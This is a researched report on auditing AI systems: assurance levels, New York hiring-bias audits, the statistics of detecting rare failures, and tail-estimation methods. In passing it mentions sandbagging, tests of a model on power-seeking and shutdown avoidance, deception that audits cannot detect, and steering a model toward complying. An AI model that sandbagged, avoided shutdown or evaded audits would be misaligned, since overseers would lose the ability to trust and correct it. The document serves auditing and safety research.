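A log of real use can contain any failure that has already happened, including one nobody thought to test for. It also shows how often triggering conditions arise. If the payment agent makes 10,000 payments a day, a confirmation goes missing about every five days, so two months of logs will contain about 12 cases. If the agent misbehaves in a quarter of them, about three customers will have lost their money.

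Those losses are the main drawback, and logs are of little use before release. But logs can record near misses, such as a second payment that the bank blocked. The 12 missing confirmations are valuable too, even if the agent handled them all correctly, because a tester can see from them which situation to recreate.

A log can also show no errors when the agent has made one. The agent's log might list two payments as successful when the company owed only one, and someone would have to compare the log with the invoices to find the mistake. Investigators did a similar check in a different setting when they scanned stored transcripts after the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

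Experts disagree about how much auditors should rely on real use. Chiodo argues in Krywko's article that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is unconvinced by random sampling of real conversations, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. The two positions are compatible, since logs are good evidence of how a system behaves in situations it has already encountered, and auditors can use tests to create new ones.

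### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit at a higher level lasts longer and gives auditors access to more of the company. The table gives the main entries for each level.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
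| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; grey-box access, safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Negligence; departures from policy; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware supply chains |
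| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the only achievable level. In an early example of an AAL-1 audit, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

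The third column lists mostly human failings. AAL-2 addresses carelessness by the company, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 increasingly address dishonesty. Unknown model behaviour appears only as a dangerous ability under AAL-1 and perhaps as one of the "significant safety gaps" under AAL-3. The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditor. The developer of the payment agent isn't misleading anyone, so an auditor could confirm every claim it makes, at any level, and still miss the repeated payments.

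The higher levels can still help auditors find unknown failures. Under the proposal, auditors should cover unintended behaviour, such as the permanent deletion of critical files. At AAL-2, they carry out extensive red teaming and look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. At AAL-3, they also study the model's internal workings and monitor its behaviour continuously. Any of these methods could expose the repeated payments, and each level gives auditors more chances to find them.

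But the levels don't specify how rare a failure that search should be able to find, or how many runs a tester should make in unusual conditions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques are one of the main remaining uncertainties at AAL-3. They also expect auditors at AAL-4 to quickly detect any breach of the assumptions behind a company's key safety claims. This works for assumptions that someone has written down, but the payment agent's developer never thought to write down that each invoice would be paid only once.

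### New York City's hiring audits

Some audits examine a system's actual decisions rather than paperwork. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial products.

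The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

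*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) analysed 116 of these audits, published in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own data, even if it used a different cut-off score from the others. Another 16% used test data. In some of those, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results had nothing to do with the tool.

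Missing data was a wider problem, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let *n* be the number of applicants recorded as belonging to a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, then

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

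In the example above, 40 of 100 women advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them advanced. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2, although the published ratio would be 0.8. In the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the same assumption. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

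The law also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids noisy statistics, but an audit can then omit a tool's worst behaviour if that behaviour affects only a small group.

The city's checks on these audits were also weak. The New York State Comptroller examined those checks in a December 2025 audit, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

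Hiring bias appears in averages over many decisions, so it should be much easier to measure than a rare catastrophe. The New York audits show that even behavioural evidence can be nearly uninformative if nobody checks where the data came from and whether it matches the system in use.

### What the rules require now

The European Union has the strongest powers to obtain behavioural evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Developers who follow the EU Code of Practice must test their models, so the Code requires behavioural as well as process evidence. But much of this evidence reaches the Office through the developer's own account. Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide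 what is relevant and how to describe it.

California's SB 53 relies more on process evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts the leading developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies report. That evidence can include test results, but the developer chooses the tests. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the EU Code covers it fully.

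*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, summarises laws on outside auditors that three states passed in 2026. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on auditors' access and on publication of the results. California will set up working groups to write standards for auditors, and a register that every AI auditor must join. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. Transparency Coalition, which supports these laws, describes the auditor's task as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. That mainly requires process evidence, though an auditor needs behavioural evidence to confirm that a technical safeguard works.

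At the federal level, there is only a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls were working, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

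In December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

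This agreement may or may not produce behavioural evidence, depending on what "working" comes to mean. An auditor could confirm that a control exists, has an owner and appears in the minutes, or could try to make the system do what the control is supposed to prevent. For the payment agent, an auditor using the first method would find a document describing a spending limit. An auditor using the second would withhold a bank confirmation and watch what happened to the account.

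### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even good behavioural evidence cannot prevent failures if the developer ignores it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

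Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A developer may fix a flaw quietly, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who showed it was needed. It may also have good security reasons not to describe a fix. But customers and regulators cannot distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so after a finding is published they are often unsure whether the danger remains. An auditor with access to the company could find out by asking what it changed after each finding and then repeating the test that exposed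 the problem.

The public record may also leave out findings that companies did not want published. All twelve safety frameworks scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

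## How many tests a rare failure takes to show

Tests can miss a rare failure if there are too few of them, even when they are run on the right version of a system and reported honestly. A short calculation gives the number needed. Engineers used it decades ago to work out how much they could prove about aircraft software by testing it.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Take a chat assistant that gives dangerously wrong advice once in 100,000 uses, and an auditor who checks its robustness with 1,000 tests. Let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of tests. A single test has a chance of 1 − p of coming out clean. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. In every other case the auditor sees at least one failure, so

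detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the assistant fails on average once in 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 independent tests is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli derived the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for control software that handles at least ten inputs a second.

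If people use the assistant 100 million times a day, the failure that the auditor almost certainly missed will happen about 1,000 times a day. If the auditor gave the flaw a 10% probability before the audit, the pass should lower that only to about 9.9%, by Bayes' rule as in the first section.

### What a clean run rules out

In practice the auditor doesn't know the failure rate. What the auditor has is a clean run of tests, and the useful question is which rates that run makes implausible. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

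(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. For other levels of confidence, only the 3 changes, to 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | 95% upper bound if all tests are clean | Failures a day at that bound, with 100 million uses |
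|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 33 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% figure means a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance if the true rate were above the bound. The probability that the true rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor believed before the tests. If an auditor initially gave the flaw a 10% probability, a clean run of 300,000 tests would lower that to about 0.6%.

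Running 300,000 tests would cost $3,000 at one cent per question, but $1.5 million at $5 for each long task by an AI agent. Test sets are usually much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with the billions a day that models receive in use.

Sets of that size are large enough to find common failures. A failure that occurs once in 50 uses takes only about 150 tests to find with 95% probability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes spot checks on whether researchers understand their AI-written work. It relies on this kind of sampling because the checks are meant to find a systematic lack of understanding.

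### Two runs in the right situation

Now suppose the assistant gives the dangerous advice only when a user switches from kilograms to pounds halfway through a question about a drug dose. This happens once in 100,000 uses, and when it does, the assistant gets the dose wrong 80% of the time. The overall failure rate is one in 125,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests have about a 0.8% chance of revealing the problem.

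A tester who switches units on purpose has an 80% chance of seeing the failure on the first try. The chance that two runs both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so two runs expose the failure 96% of the time. Matching that would take about 400,000 ordinary tests.

This comparison is a little unfair, since the tester had to know what to try. Suppose instead that the tester doesn't know, and runs each of 500 unusual situations twice, again for a total of 1,000 tests. If the list includes the switch of units, the chance of detection is 96%, so this approach is more likely to find the failure than 1,000 ordinary tests as long as there is at least a 1-in-120 chance that the switch is on the list. A pharmacist or an experienced engineer should be able to do much better than that for many failures, though perhaps not for one with a bizarre trigger.

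Even if the assistant failed in only 5% of these conversations, about 60 runs would find the problem with 95% probability. By contrast, doubling the number of ordinary tests from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the chance of finding it from 0.8% to 1.6%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on choosing situations before adding more tests. This doesn't help with failures that occur at random, because no situation makes them more likely.

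Directed tests can also support strong claims when they find no failures. If 300 runs with switched units produce no wrong doses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong doses when units are switched is 1%. If the developer's logs show that users switch units once in 100,000 uses, the bound on wrong doses from switched units is one in ten million uses. An auditor would need about 30 million ordinary tests without a failure to support the same bound. But the directed runs give no information about wrong doses that arise in other ways.

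### When tests are not independent

Auditors often enlarge a test set by rewording its items, as Emmerson and colleagues did. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of ten versions each of 100 situations. If the failure depends on the situation and hardly at all on the wording, the ten versions will nearly always give the same result. The auditor effectively has 100 tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 333 to 1 in 33.

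A similar mistake can make layers of protection look better than they are. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, a rate that would take far more tests to measure directly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this multiplication is unsafe because an input that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for another, even when separate teams wrote them. In experiments, combining such programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. If the filter misses one in ten of the particular dangerous answers this model gives, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the multiplied figure.

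The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would make the problem harder, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each stage of use. Zhao and colleagues say that assuming a constant rate and independent events is often an acceptable approximation, but that it may not hold when a developer updates the system or moves it somewhere new.

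### When tests do not resemble real use

Littlewood and Strigini observe that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so testers can't simply apply a result from one environment to a different one.

The payment agent from the previous section repeats a payment when the bank's confirmation fails to arrive. If the simulated bank used in testing always confirms, the failure rate there is zero, and even a million tests won't find the fault. The rule of three would still give an upper bound of three failures per million, but that bound applies only when banks always confirm.

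It can be useful to make confirmations fail more often in tests than they do in real use. A tester who makes them fail in half of all runs is far more likely to see repeated payments, but can't report the test's failure rate as the rate for customers. To estimate the customer rate from the test results, the auditor needs to know how often confirmations fail in real use.

### When the grader makes mistakes

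Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. For large test sets, auditors may give this work to a language model, whose errors can easily outnumber the actual failures.

Suppose the auditor runs 300,000 ordinary tests on the assistant that fails once in 100,000 uses. About three real failures will occur. The grader recognises 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, which would be excellent performance for most purposes. The share of answers it flags is

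p × share of failures recognised + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The grader flags about 0.1009% of the flawed assistant's answers and 0.1% of a sound one's, or about 303 and 300 answers. Chance alone would typically move either count by about 17, so the total can't be used to tell the two assistants apart.

The auditor can still find the failures by reading all the flagged answers, which might take a day or two. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be 15,000 flagged answers to read.

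If the grader misses a random 10% of failures, the auditor can compensate by running about a tenth more tests. But if the grader confuses pounds and kilograms in the same way as the assistant, it will approve every wrong dose that results, however many tests the auditor runs.

Directed tests make false alarms less of a problem. When the assistant fails in 80% of runs with switched units, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% hardly matters.

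### The limits engineers found in the 1990s

Regulators commonly ask that critical systems in passenger aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall chance.

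Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and still 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing each fault as it appears would still take too long to reach the aircraft target. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Even if progress continued along the same curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

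Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones for last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't assume that all their earlier results still hold. Likewise, a developer that retrains a model after a failed audit and repeats only the test it failed can't assume that the model would still pass the others.

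Littlewood and Strigini also state the limit without using confidence levels. Someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give even odds that it will run as long again without failing. By that reasoning, an assistant that passes 1,000 tests has a 50% chance of getting through its next 1,000 uses without a failure. At 100 million uses a day, those 1,000 uses take less than a second. In practice, people know more about a product than its test record, but any greater confidence has to come from that other knowledge.

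In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. But deaths will presumably occur, and estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars before release by test-driving alone.

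### What has changed since

Fleets have grown, and a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By the company's figures, its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death over that distance, while average human drivers would have had about 58. These figures are strong evidence about a kind of crash that once looked very hard to measure.

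Waymo's city figures also show that a rate of zero is stronger evidence when it covers more miles. The company lists a serious-crash rate of 0.00 per million miles for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, the bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

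The cars drove these miles while carrying the public, so the record doesn't overturn Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. Analysts also note that the cars had driven only on city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). An auditor could not use the same record to approve the cars for unmapped country lanes.

Testing has also become cheaper. Butler and Finelli had already found an exception to their own argument. If a system handles only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it against the aircraft target in 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a company that only follows them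 may miss a chance to reduce risk.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that fast computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation and the grader can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, though some readers believed they had. How much testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want.

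Other researchers try to get more from each test, as Jones and colleagues do by forecasting rare behaviours from much smaller samples.

Zhao and colleagues responded to Kalra and Paddock by adding evidence from before the road tests. A driverless car may have a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning, and engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. The payment agent's equivalent would be an hourly spending limit written in ordinary code.

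An assessor might be 80% confident, for example, that the failure rate is below some target, without being able to say how likely each possible rate is. Zhao and colleagues consider every complete set of beliefs that fits this partial one and use the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the assessor starts with strong evidence, the road tests can support claims that they could not support alone, but they still cannot show that some targets are met.

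A principle audit collects a lot of process evidence that could support this starting confidence, but it is hard to know how much confidence good practice justifies. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten safe products in a row would give the eleventh about a 92% chance of being safe, which would be acceptable for a spam filter but far too low for a nuclear reactor. In 2011 they found little hard evidence of how well recommended practices worked, and no agreement about what compliance with IEC 61508, a leading safety standard, implied about a system's reliability.

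### The smallest rate the tests could have revealed

An auditor can show the limits of a clean result by reporting the smallest failure rate that the tests were likely to reveal. Medical researchers have done something similar for years. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to use the rule of three for a suspected side effect that never appeared in trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

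For the chat assistant, the entry under robustness could read: "We ran 1,000 tests that resembled ordinary use and saw no dangerous advice. These tests had a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs at least once in 333 uses. They would probably have missed one that occurs less than once in 1,500 uses." The chance of detection falls below half at a failure rate of about one in 1,500.

The auditor must report the confidence level with the rate. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, and at that level the same 1,000 clean tests would support a bound of about 1 in 1,400. The auditor should also correct for known weaknesses in the tests. If the grader recognises only 80% of failures, the 1,000 tests count as 800, and the bound at 95% confidence becomes 1 in 267. If many tests are rewordings of each other, the auditor should count distinct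 situations instead of tests.

Directed tests need separate entries, each giving the situation, the number of runs and the smallest conditional failure rate they could have revealed. With fewer than about 30 runs, the rule of three is too rough, and the exact rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of runs. This rate is about 14% for twenty clean runs with switched units and 78% for two. Two runs are therefore enough to expose a failure that happens 80% of the time, but both could easily come out clean if the failure happens half the time.

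The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The assistant's true failure rate may be far below 1 in 333, or above it if the tests left out whatever triggers the failure. One of Zhao's co-authors argues in a message to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation is still useful, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions is certainly too strong. A developer with 1,000 clean tests that advertises fewer than one dangerous answer in a million uses would need about 3 million clean tests to support the claim by testing alone.

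## Methods that search for rare failures directly

A developer that can't run three million tests can still learn something about failures that rare. It can use tail estimation, a group of statistical methods that estimate the probability of events too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. It can also have an AI system search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Both approaches take more resources than a questionnaire and depend on assumptions that an auditor needs to check.

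### Forecasting from extremes

Language models usually vary their answers, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply when asked again. Two queries can both get a refusal in an audit even though one would draw out a dangerous answer once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of drawing out such an answer its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast how high they will go across a much larger number of queries.

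The auditor measures the elicitation probability *p* for each of perhaps 1,000 queries and converts it to a score that rises with *p*:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Let S be the share of queries that score above s. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of S should fall in a straight line as the score rises:

ln S = a × s + b

The auditor fits a and b to the ten highest scores. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the top 1/n of all queries, so setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

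s = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which produces the line.

Suppose the tenth-worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the worst has 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. If the line passes through both points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the dangerous answer about once in 460 tries, the worst of 100,000 once in 60, and the worst of a million once in 15. The auditor may be able to make this forecast without having seen a dangerous answer.

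To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

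Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important data elsewhere. The model answered under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application. In samples where no prompt had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

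These experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the line to stay accurate for larger deployments, but checking this at the scale of a real service would require generating millions or billions of queries. Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. A developer can calculate the probability of one exact sentence from the model's word probabilities, but for a broad behaviour they have to sample many answers to each query. For 1,000 queries with 100 answers each, that takes 100,000 runs.

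Forecasting from extremes also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Even when they do, it can miss a failure with a sharp trigger, because it works best when risk rises gradually from safe queries to dangerous ones. For example, the chat assistant from the previous section gets doses wrong 80% of the time when a user switches from kilograms to pounds. If it almost never errs otherwise, the ten highest scores from 1,000 ordinary questions won't reveal this failure.

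### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with less computation. They first showed that testing only one answer per question can miss harmful responses. They put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions had at least one harmful answer. This took more than three million answers for one model.

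Importance sampling avoids most of this work by taking the answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals that pushes it towards complying. A judge model marks each answer as harmful (1) or not (0), and the auditor weights the marks:

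estimated rate = average of (mark × probability of the answer from the real model ÷ probability of the answer from the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives 500 answers, 250 of them harmful, and it was 5,000 times more likely than the real model to give each harmful one. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so the total is 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or a rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the auditor would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful answer.

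The unsafe version needs careful tuning. Steering that is too weak produces few harmful answers to count, while steering that is too strong produces answers that the real model would hardly ever give, which add almost nothing to the estimate. Angell and colleagues used a search procedure to choose the settings, including whether to switch back to the real model partway through an answer. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

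Because these estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question was how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%. An auditor who measured only the original wording would have wrongly concluded that Phi-4 almost never gives harmful answers to this request.

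They then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the questions at random, so most of the original questions probably had reworded versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of a question on a new subject would be harder.

An auditor needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to build the unsafe version, so the many evaluators with only black-box access can't use this method. The judge can also make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations but no results. In a long task such as the payment agent's, the probability ratios multiply from step to step, which tends to make this kind of estimate much noisier.

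### Sequential simulation

An outsider with no access to the weights can use RareTrap, a method described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026). It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, the chance that a response exceeds 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) equals the chance that it exceeds 500, times the chance that a response over 500 also exceeds 1,000, and so on up to 6,000.

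The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, keeping only changes whose responses still pass the threshold, until there is a new set of 1,000.
3. Keep the top tenth again, set a higher threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the set reaches the target.
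4. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold by the share of the last set that reached the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the final set reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

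Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models for runaway length and ten of them for endless repetition. These faults waste money and computing power but are far from catastrophic. The researchers compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four set-ups and found close agreement, but they do not claim it is accurate for probabilities below the range they checked.

They also state that the results are not estimates of how often the faults occur in real use. The prompts are strings of tokens that a formula generates from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second language model. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but of little use for predicting a customer's bills next month.

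Applying RareTrap to grave harm would require a score that rises as the system gets closer to causing it. Length works well as a score because a run that reaches 2,000 tokens is partway to 6,000. For the payment agent, an auditor could count repeated payments, but the count would be zero in every run where the bank's confirmation arrived. The procedure would then have no basis for choosing among those runs.

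### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation starts from realistic use rather than a particular failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and graders count the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often the new model will produce it in use. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

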